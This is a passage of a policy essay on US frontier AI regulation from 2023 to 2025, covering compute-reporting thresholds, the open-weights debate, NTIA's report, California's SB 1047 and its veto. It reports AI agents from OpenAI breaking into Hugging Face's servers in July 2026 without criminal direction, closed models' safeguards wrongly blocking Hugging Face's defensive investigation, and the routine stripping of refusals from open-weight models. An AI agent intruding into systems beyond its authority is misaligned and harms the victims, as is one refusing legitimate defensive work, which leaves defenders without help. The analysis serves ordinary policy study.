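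Opponents also predicted that a registry would lead to permits. They could quote the proposal itself, in which Hadfield and colleagues describe registration as "an important foundational step" wherever policymakers later want licences. The senators' plan, which added a licence to the order's reporting duty, appeared less than six months after Biden signed the order. But Congress never passed it, and the reporting duty ended without becoming anything stricter. When reporting duties later returned in state statutes, they came without a licence. *AI Model Registries*, a fuller version of the registry idea by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, with Hadfield as a co-author, moves the report to a later stage, before public deployment. So far, permits have met more political resistance than opponents predicted.

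### An emergency statute and a file of secrets

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to make sure the armed forces could get steel and other supplies. Critics, many of them Republicans and business groups, said that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial product that Congress had declined to regulate. They argued that if a president can declare software vital to defence and then demand test results from its makers, the same reasoning would apply to almost any industry.

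The government based its reply on the text of the act, which lets the president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and defines national defence to include homeland security. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the government argued that weapons makers and cybersecurity companies will build frontier models into their products, so it needs to know how many American companies can supply such models, whether the models are reliable and how well the companies protect them. It said it also needs to prepare for enemies who use such models.

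The defence rationale is convincing for a survey of who is building what, the kind the Commerce Department has long done for other industries. It is weaker for permanent quarterly reports that include tests of self-replication, which seem meant more for public safety than for procurement. The rationale should also concern civil libertarians, for a reason critics seldom mentioned. The notice says the government must be ready to ensure that these models are available to the defence industry, so reports collected for safety can also help the government as a customer. No court ruled on any of this before the order lapsed.

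Companies also complained that the government might leak what they told it. The size of a training run reveals a company's strategy, and a description of its security measures helps attackers. Anderljung and colleagues recommend collecting only what is clearly necessary, deleting it on a schedule and showing it to few people. The Commerce Department promised confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act, but a legal promise binds officials and does not stop hackers. In the summer of 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had broken into government email accounts. News reports identified Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would soon receive the companies' reports, as one of the victims.

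That incident is a good argument for short reports. A government can prepare for a new model if it knows the developer, the dates, the rough size and the test results, and it can inspect the company's security arrangements on site without keeping a copy of the details. The reporting requirements in the order and the proposed rule were rather broader than this.

### Does 10^26 pick out the right models?

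The order's reporting requirement depended on a numerical threshold, which drew criticism from the start. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, criticized it in her response to the Commerce Department's proposal, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). The fullest debate was between researchers who agreed on most of the facts.

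Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm. Developers can calculate the amount of compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity. Reaching the threshold is hard without spending a great deal of money, so the rule doesn't affect small developers. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk, and to use tests of the model itself to decide what the developer must do.

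Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Smaller models regularly overtake larger predecessors thanks to better data and training methods, and techniques applied after training improve a model's performance without adding much compute. She also argued that governments had offered little justification for choosing 10^26 in particular. If they must use a threshold, she wanted it to change as the field did and to be one measure among several. Hooker had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which suggested compute as an initial test and said in the same passage that better data and algorithms could substitute for it.

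A short calculation shows how quickly a fixed number ages. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, after t years it takes 10^26 ÷ 3^t. It falls below 10^25 when

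3^t > 10, so t > log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

That is about 25 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the rate higher in January 2025, at a guess of around fourfold a year:

t > log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years,

or about 20 months. A capability that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would therefore have dropped below even the European threshold by December 2025 at the first rate, and by the summer of 2025 at the second. The uncertainty is wide. Ho and colleagues' own range for the halving time runs from five to fourteen months, which puts the crossing anywhere between 17 months and almost four years.

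Extending this line indefinitely would be a mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Small models improved much more slowly than the average rate. So if a capability gets ten times cheaper in two years, a hobbyist won't necessarily have it in six years.

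Events in 2025 mostly supported Hooker's argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also distilled R1 by training much smaller models on some 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several of the same tests.

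Both o1 and R1 also do better when they generate a longer chain of reasoning before answering. This computation happens at *inference*, when someone uses the model, so developers can now improve performance without adding to the training compute that the threshold measures. Later that year, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

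Part of Heim and Koessler's case still holds. A threshold can identify companies that spend enormous sums on training, and these are mostly the ones that reach new capabilities first. But it can't keep a capability scarce, and a law that exempted every model below 10^26 from scrutiny would have missed R1. Covering a model that turns out to be harmless is a small burden if the developer only has to file a report, but if the developer needs a licence, both covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones become serious errors. State statutes and bills from 2026 still use the 10^26 figure, though the order is no longer in force.

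Some later proposals also use spending or revenue to decide which developers are covered. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines computing power with computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempts start-ups. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours regulation, warns that thresholds based only on a model's characteristics may become obsolete. It proposes covering developers that spent at least $100 million on computation for frontier training in the past year, or frontier developers with $500 million in annual revenue from AI. Spending tests can cover a large company that trains efficiently enough to stay below 10^26 operations, but they miss efficient newcomers. DeepSeek's reported cost for V3's final training run, for example, was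 under $6 million. A threshold based on capabilities, which Altman originally preferred, would cover both kinds of developer, but someone has to test the model first, and by then it is too late for notice before training.

### Revocation, and the missing reports

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, which rescinded many of Biden's actions at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had not yet finalized its quarterly reporting rule. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, reads the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation. The federal scheme that followed in June 2026 was voluntary.

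The public knows very little about what the government received. The September 2024 proposal distinguishes companies that had already submitted complete answers to the January survey from those that had not, so some presumably had. It doesn't name or count them, and the Defense Production Act kept their answers confidential. The interim threshold may not have covered any finished general-purpose model in the order's first year. Epoch AI estimates that the first known model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, after the order was revoked. But companies also had to report planned training runs, and by late 2024 several were planning runs of that size.

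The first American duty to report training runs left almost no evidence about whether such duties work. Supporters can't cite an emergency that the reports helped officials handle, and opponents have no example of a leaked secret or a company that the paperwork drove out of business. The reports were confidential, which protected the companies but prevented anyone outside the government from judging the scheme. Because a president had created the duty by executive order, the next president was able to end it with another order.

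## 2023 and 2024: the case for and against releasing weights

The reporting duty in Biden's order left developers free to publish a finished model. By the time he signed it, two generations of Meta's language models were already in circulation. Early in 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first, LLaMA, to researchers who filled in a form and agreed not to use them commercially, but within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Kapoor and colleagues recount that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to object to how the company had released the model.

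Meta released Llama 2 more openly in July 2023, letting businesses as well as researchers download the weights under its licence. No disaster followed, and supporters of release counted this as evidence for their side. Opponents thought Llama 2 was too weak to prove much. The earlier leak also made them worry that a stronger model could be leaked too, since a developer that gives its weights to selected outsiders may in effect have given them to everyone.

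### Why some models might be too dangerous to release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case against release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that open release had done more good than harm up to then, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable of causing the worst harms. Their argument concerns models they expected soon, which might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They think developers should withhold the weights of some of those models, at least at first, because nobody can recall published weights or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards.

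A developer can't recall model weights after releasing them. If it later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it, and a malicious user who relies on the flaw has good reason not to.

Monitoring a closed service can expose misuse. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News reports that the company banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. If those people had been running downloaded weights, Anthropic would probably never have known. Even with a closed service, though, a developer catches only the misuse it recognises.

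People routinely remove the safeguards from open models. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that a version without refusals exists for every open-weight model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the usual label for such versions. A developer that tests a model with its refusals in place therefore learns little about the model that attackers will use. Seger and colleagues want developers to consider what a model could do after someone modifies it, including any dangerous abilities that further training might add.

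Supporters of release often point to open-source software, where many people read the code, find bugs and fix them. Seger and colleagues doubt that models work the same way. Finding a safety flaw in a model takes a lot of time and money. Defenders then have to fix it, which attackers don't, and often nobody knows a straightforward way to do so. Seger and colleagues conclude that openness, which has favoured defenders in ordinary software, may favour attackers once models are capable enough.

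Seger and colleagues would preserve some benefits of openness by other means, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors deeper access than the public gets. But the developer decides who gets this access, and it has little reason to include its harshest critics. A law could require the developer to include them, and Seger and colleagues do want governments to oversee release decisions when the stakes are high enough.

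### What open weights make possible

Kapoor and colleagues make the most careful case for release. Most of the 25 authors work at universities and non-profits, but some work at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, so the paper is not wholly independent of companies that benefit from release.

Part of their case is that outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and that some experiments are impossible on a closed service. One team wanted to simulate how people behave online, including abuse, which a commercial model's filters would have suppressed. Closed developers also retire models regularly, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Kapoor and colleagues concede that weights are not enough for some research. Finding the source of a model's bias, for example, also requires the training data, which most developers of open models withhold.

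Openness also helps attackers, who can study the same weights. Researchers have used open models to develop attacks that then worked on closed ones. Developers of closed models can learn from this research about a weakness they need to fix, but anyone else can use it to exploit the weakness until it is fixed.

The argument that a hospital can keep its data in-house has held up well. In 2024 a hospital might have had to choose between privacy and quality. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. This suggests that hospitals no longer had to make that choice, at least for that task.

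On competition, Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. A start-up that downloads the weights can spend that money on adapting the model instead. They compare the danger of relying on a few models to Meltdown and Spectre, two faults in widely used processors that exposed a large share of the world's computers at once. But they also say that hardly anyone had measured these economic benefits.

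A more recent argument for releasing weights is that defenders may need open models to respond to an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. Developers of closed models could approve trusted defenders in advance, but a company without that approval can't wait for an application to go through during a break-in.

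### Keeping AI out of a few hands

Zuckerberg made the best-known case for release in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook proprietary versions of Unix. He argued that customers would get models they could adapt, run cheaply and keep. Meta would benefit too, because its business does not depend on selling access to models and it had long resented Apple's rules for its apps. He also argued that Chinese spies would steal closed models, leaving only a few big companies and America's adversaries with the technology.

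On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their far greater computing power to check bad actors. This is plausible for fraud or propaganda, where a platform can screen every message an attacker sends. It is much less plausible for a biological weapon, because the attacker has to succeed only once and a defender with a thousand times the computing power still has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

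The worry about concentrated power does not depend on Meta's interests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say. As people come to search, write and communicate through such models, the developer begins to have the kind of power over public debate that social media companies have. A government that can pressure the company shares that power. If the weights are public, others can build a model that follows different rules, and neither the company nor the government can switch it off.

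However, publishing a model's weights does not give the public the means to train the next model. Kapoor and colleagues expect openness to do little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. The public gets frontier weights only as long as some company can afford to train the models and sees an advantage in giving the weights away. Seger and colleagues would address the concentration of power through democratic oversight of developers. This appeals to people who fear companies, but it will not reassure those who also fear the state, because the state would do the overseeing.

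Meta's conduct since the letter shows how much the public depends on the company's decisions. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models as open weights, but not the largest, Behemoth, which it said was still in training. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Nobel and colleagues note. CBS News still counted Meta among the companies offering open-weight models in 2026, but the company now decides case by case which models to open. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 405B can keep using it whatever Meta decides.

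### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues also tried to make the argument about misuse more precise by focusing on *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as search engines and closed models. A model that explains something already on Wikipedia may look alarming but adds very little risk. They divided the analysis into six steps. In the table, the cyberattack column follows their own worked example. The biology column draws mostly on their review of a 2023 paper in which Anjali Gopal and colleagues examined whether future open models would give many people access to pandemic viruses.

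| Step | Help with a cyberattack: finding software flaws automatically | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws they can exploit | A person without training obtains or makes a pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| 2. Measure the risk without open models | Attackers have used automated tools for years and need only one flaw | The 2023 paper offers no estimate, though much of the information is already public |
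| 3. List the existing defences | Companies use the same tools to find flaws first, pay outsiders to report them, and layer their protections | Few people have the skills, and controls limit access to some materials and equipment |
| 4. Find evidence of added risk | In early 2024, no known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Two early studies found no significant advantage over the Internet in gathering information |
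| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the models too | Uncertain. The 2023 paper proposes liability and insurance but has no evidence that they would work |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools, and better models do not tip the balance towards attackers | Information is not the main obstacle, and future models will not supply practical skill |

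Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. They gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, and both models found the flaw. Programmers ask that kind of question every day, so the company behind a closed model can't easily tell which users are attackers. If it can't tell, keeping the model closed adds little protection.

This rating depended on the assumptions in the last row and should not be applied to the models of 2026. Criminals have since built tools on open models. One is WormGPT, which writes malicious software and convincing fraudulent emails. Nobel and colleagues trace it to the open GPT-J model. The break-in at Hugging Face is more serious evidence of the danger, because AI agents carried it out. Those agents belonged to a closed developer, so the break-in is not evidence that open models are worse. But if a model that capable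 were available to download, any attacker could get it, and no company could shut it off.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found gaps in six, including the biology analysis. They stress that these gaps do not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to establish that open models add to the danger. They also applied the six steps to fake sexual images of real people and found considerable added risk. People can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, the models run on an ordinary laptop, and victims had already come forward. The framework can therefore count against an open model when there is good evidence of harm.

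Its limits are that it covers only threats somebody has thought of, and that it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release. The choice of baseline can also mislead. Suppose each new open model adds 10 percent to the risk its predecessor left. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6.

An analyst can avoid this by measuring every model against the same fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the Internet alone.

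### What NTIA recommended

Biden's executive order also asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the study and received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also argued that an immediate ban on releases would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence the government needed.

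NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and made it stricter. To count in favour of a restriction, a risk has to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, smaller models and other technology. It also has to exceed the risk from weights already downloaded, because restricting a new model does nothing about the old ones. But this last requirement brings back the problem of a baseline that moves with each release. NTIA seems to have seen the danger, as it warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

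NTIA's plan relied on the lead that closed models have over open ones. Open models will probably gain a dangerous ability some time after the best closed model does, and NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". It proposed that the government test closed models as an early warning, set thresholds for each risk in advance, and consider restrictions if a model crosses them and the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. An appendix illustrates how this might work for weapons, based on how much training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy.

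In NTIA's example, restricting weights is an option if the model would enable an average adult or a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree, even if the law tightly controls the materials. It is also an option if the model would enable someone with a master's degree, unless the materials are tightly controlled. If the user would still need a doctorate, NTIA suggests measures aimed at the materials or at closed services instead. The agency presented the example as a template and left the real thresholds to specialists.

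The plan has two problems. The first, which NTIA admitted, is that evidence that a model is dangerous may appear only after its release, when a restriction comes too late. Testing closed models first is a sensible answer, but only if the government can act before open models catch up, and estimates of that lag vary from about three months to a year. The Commerce Department had still not finished its rule on reporting training runs almost fifteen months after Biden ordered it. The second problem is that the plan depends on monitoring, and NTIA said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

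Another weakness is that the study covered only models with at least ten billion weights. This mostly excluded the best-documented harm from open weights, which is the use of models to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. The agency noted that many of the models people use for this are much smaller.

### A trial with novices

NTIA stated in 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than the Internet did. The best public test of that claim for biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, recruited in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic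 sequence. One group could use only the Internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required designing genetic material. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The people with AI models considered the models less useful at the end than in the second week.

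Those results count against the common inference from exam scores to practical danger, since models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests. Models may still have helped. People with models did better in four of the five tasks, and for almost every intermediate step that the researchers recorded, more of them reached it. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of people without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

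So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect on the main outcome. In the Internet group, 5 of 76 people (6.6 percent) succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 in the other group (17 percent) would have had to succeed for the difference to pass the researchers' significance test. Even if the models had doubled a novice's chances, the trial would probably have missed it. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that doubling.

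The trial also provides little evidence about experts, teams, or people with more than eight weeks. It tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved considerably since. It compared closed models with the Internet, so it is only indirect evidence about open weights. But the classifiers were off, so participants had something closer to what an equally capable open model would offer.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

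One of the main arguments against releasing weights would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that users cannot remove. Users can remove most safeguards because these only suppress knowledge the model still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out by training language models from scratch on data filtered to exclude text on areas of biology that could contribute to a weapon. The strictest filter discarded about 8 percent of the training documents. Another version, which included a second, more careful check, added less than 1 percent to the computation.

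The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material over 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards generally failed within a few hundred steps. This large improvement weakens the argument that safeguards on open weights are bound to be useless.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood a combination of retraining and supplied information. The models were also small. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, so by the usual formula it took

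6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

about one 1,700th of the computation behind Llama 3.1 405B. A much larger model might work out some of what it had never read. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford offered some reassurance on this point in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026). They filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and found that the method worked better as their models grew, though their largest was still far below the frontier.

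Filtering training data also works better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. A developer can leave out specialised virology and still have a useful assistant, but the assistant needs to know programming, and a model that can repair code can probably also find flaws to exploit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes benefits of open-weight models for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also raises the same concerns as Seger and colleagues about recall, monitoring and safeguards. It makes no recommendation on whether governments should restrict such models.

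### Have NTIA's conditions been met?

The early warning that NTIA wanted the government to watch for has arrived. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT Agent. Neither company said it had found harm, but both admitted uncertainty even though they had an interest in calling their products safe. NTIA's flat 2024 statement that no model offered such help is no longer a reasonable starting point.

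The public evidence on biology does not justify restricting weights. The one large trial found at most a modest benefit for novices, though it could not rule out a larger one. The change since 2024 is clearer for cyberattacks, but open models have also helped defenders, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of the net effect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Two years after NTIA asked for that comparison, its test for restricting weights remains unmet, largely because so few people have made the comparison.

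A better trial would give one group of novices the Internet alone, a second a closed model with its normal protections, and a third the best open-weight model without its safeguards. The difference in results between the last two groups would measure the added risk of open weights that NTIA asked about. With roughly 300 people in each group, the trial would be about six times the size of the one by Hong and colleagues, and it would have to finish before the models it tested were out of date.

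## Late 2024 and 2025: the California veto, the federal retreat and competition with China

While NTIA was advising the federal government to monitor open models and wait, California's legislature was drafting requirements for companies that train the largest models, open or closed. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, passed both houses at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Over the following year, the federal government dropped its own rules for frontier models. Officials most often cited competition with China as the reason.

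### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the dollar figure would have risen only with inflation. At the rental price assumed earlier for Biden's order, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Once the price of an operation fell by a little under a third, the bill would no longer have covered a model just over the compute threshold.

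The bill required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm", how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill applied the idea of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

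The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the state attorney general. Because this duty applied before training, it would have roughly served as notice of a training run, although the developer would not have had to give a timetable or the size of the run. The developer would later have had to carry out an assessment before release, undergo a yearly outside audit from 2026, and report any serious safety incident within 72 hours.

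*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the June version, correctly denied that the bill created a licensing regime, since nobody needed a permit. But the bill did forbid developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred, which amounted to a power to halt, subject to a judge's agreement.

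### Shutdown, altered copies and liability

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that develop open models, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer cannot switch off a model other people have downloaded. The legislature accepted the point and limited the shutdown duty in the final text to training and to models and copies that the developer controlled.

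The fear continued after the problem had been resolved. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in a 2024 commentary for *Fortune* that a "kill switch" would devastate open source, because programmers would hesitate to build on something that might vanish. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the duty to shut a model down did not apply once the model had left its developer's control. He was right, and a student who had downloaded a model's weights would have kept them. This also meant that the duty could do nothing about a dangerous model once its weights were public.

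The rules on altered copies would have mattered much more to open developers. The bill called these copies "covered model derivatives" and required the original developer to take reasonable care that they, too, posed no unreasonable risk. Since anyone can strip the refusals from downloaded weights, a developer that wanted to publish its weights would have had to judge the model without its refusals. A weak model would pass easily, but one that could really help with a weapon might never pass, even though a competitor could sell an equally capable model behind filters. For such models the bill would have come close to banning open release. Its supporters could answer that nobody should publish a model that is catastrophic without its refusals.

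Read literally, the definition of a derivative left out the fine-tuned copies most likely to be dangerous. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model with duties of their own. Below that number of operations, the original developer stayed responsible, but the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests costs a tiny fraction of that. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, because the June version had no such minimum and the protocol still had to cover later modifications of every kind.

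Liability produced the broadest opposition. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, argued against making the builders of large models liable for how other people use them. He compared them to the maker of an electric motor, who cannot know whether a customer will put it in a blender or a bomb. This would be a powerful objection to a law that made developers liable for all misuse, but the final bill's test was whether the developer had taken reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of its protocol and by what comparable developers did. Only the attorney general could sue over a breach of the safety duties. For a model that cost $100 million in computation, the maximum civil penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

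Start-ups would still have faced some of the burden. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that Google can set up a compliance system much more easily than a start-up can. Few start-ups spend $100 million on one training run, but many build on open models from companies that do, and they would have lost out if those companies had stopped releasing those models.

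### Who wanted the law

Prominent researchers disagreed about the bill. The Markup (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, while Li opposed it along with Meta, Google, the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders.

The most useful argument for the bill came from Anthropic (2024), a company it would have regulated. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Several leading companies already had safety plans, but others had vague plans or none, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. The bill would have required every large developer to adopt a plan and be honest about it, while leaving the contents mostly to the developer. A bad plan would count against the company if something went wrong. Anthropic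 still worried that the attorney general might overreach with injunctions and thought the deadline for incident reports was too short.

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats in Congress, made the best case against the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that it relied on tests and standards that barely existed, and they wanted to control the physical materials needed for weapons instead. They added that California could not stop someone in another state from posting weights that Californians would then download. Wiener's partial answer, according to Fortune (2024), was that the bill applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. That answer works for large American developers, which could not give up the California market, but not for a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online and wants nothing from California.

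OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise national security questions, which are a federal responsibility, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision. OpenAI's letter cited Biden's executive order as evidence that the federal government was dealing with the problem, but Trump revoked the order five months later. Anthropic's prediction that Congress would not act in time has proved more accurate.

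### Newsom's reasons, and how they have fared

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill but still supported regulation, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols must be adopted, and that the state might have to act alone. He gave three reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. It did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. And it was not based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

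DeepSeek soon supplied the best evidence for Newsom's point about size. Its R1, released less than four months after the veto, came from a base model far below both of the bill's thresholds, and the state agency could have changed only one of them. But this is a reason to widen the law or add a test of capabilities, since the veto did nothing to regulate small models and left large ones free of the bill's rules too.

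His point about high-risk settings suits a different kind of law, one governing how hospitals or employers use models to make decisions, where the setting largely determines the harm. With weapons and cyberattacks, the harm depends on who is asking, and that person may be using the same general assistant that other people use for recipes. A developer can't exempt the "basic functions" of such a model from testing, because the dangerous and harmless abilities are in the same weights.

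Newsom was asking for evidence that the bill might have helped to produce, since it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Newsom's caution in 2024 looks reasonable for biology, since the trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were of little benefit to novices in a laboratory. It looks less reasonable for cyberattacks. Anthropic had told Newsom to expect serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though no criminal had directed them.

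*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, mocks the veto message for complaining that the bill both "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". This is a weak rebuttal, because a law can miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. Newsom's timing is harder to defend, because he gave these reasons after the legislature had finished, when nobody could amend the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he enlisted outside experts on the day of the veto. Their recommendations led to SB 53, the narrower disclosure law he signed a year later.

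### Washington lets go

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department issued a rule best known for limiting sales of AI chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a foreign government could download something better for free.

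The exemptions made sense as a matter of marginal risk, but oddly, a company would have needed a licence to send its most advanced weights to a data centre in, say, India, but not to publish the same weights to everyone, including China. No known finished model was above the threshold when the rule came out, so nobody learned whether this would affect anyone's decisions. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It complained that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. Those complaints were mostly about chips, so the rescission is little evidence of what the new administration thought about controlling weights.

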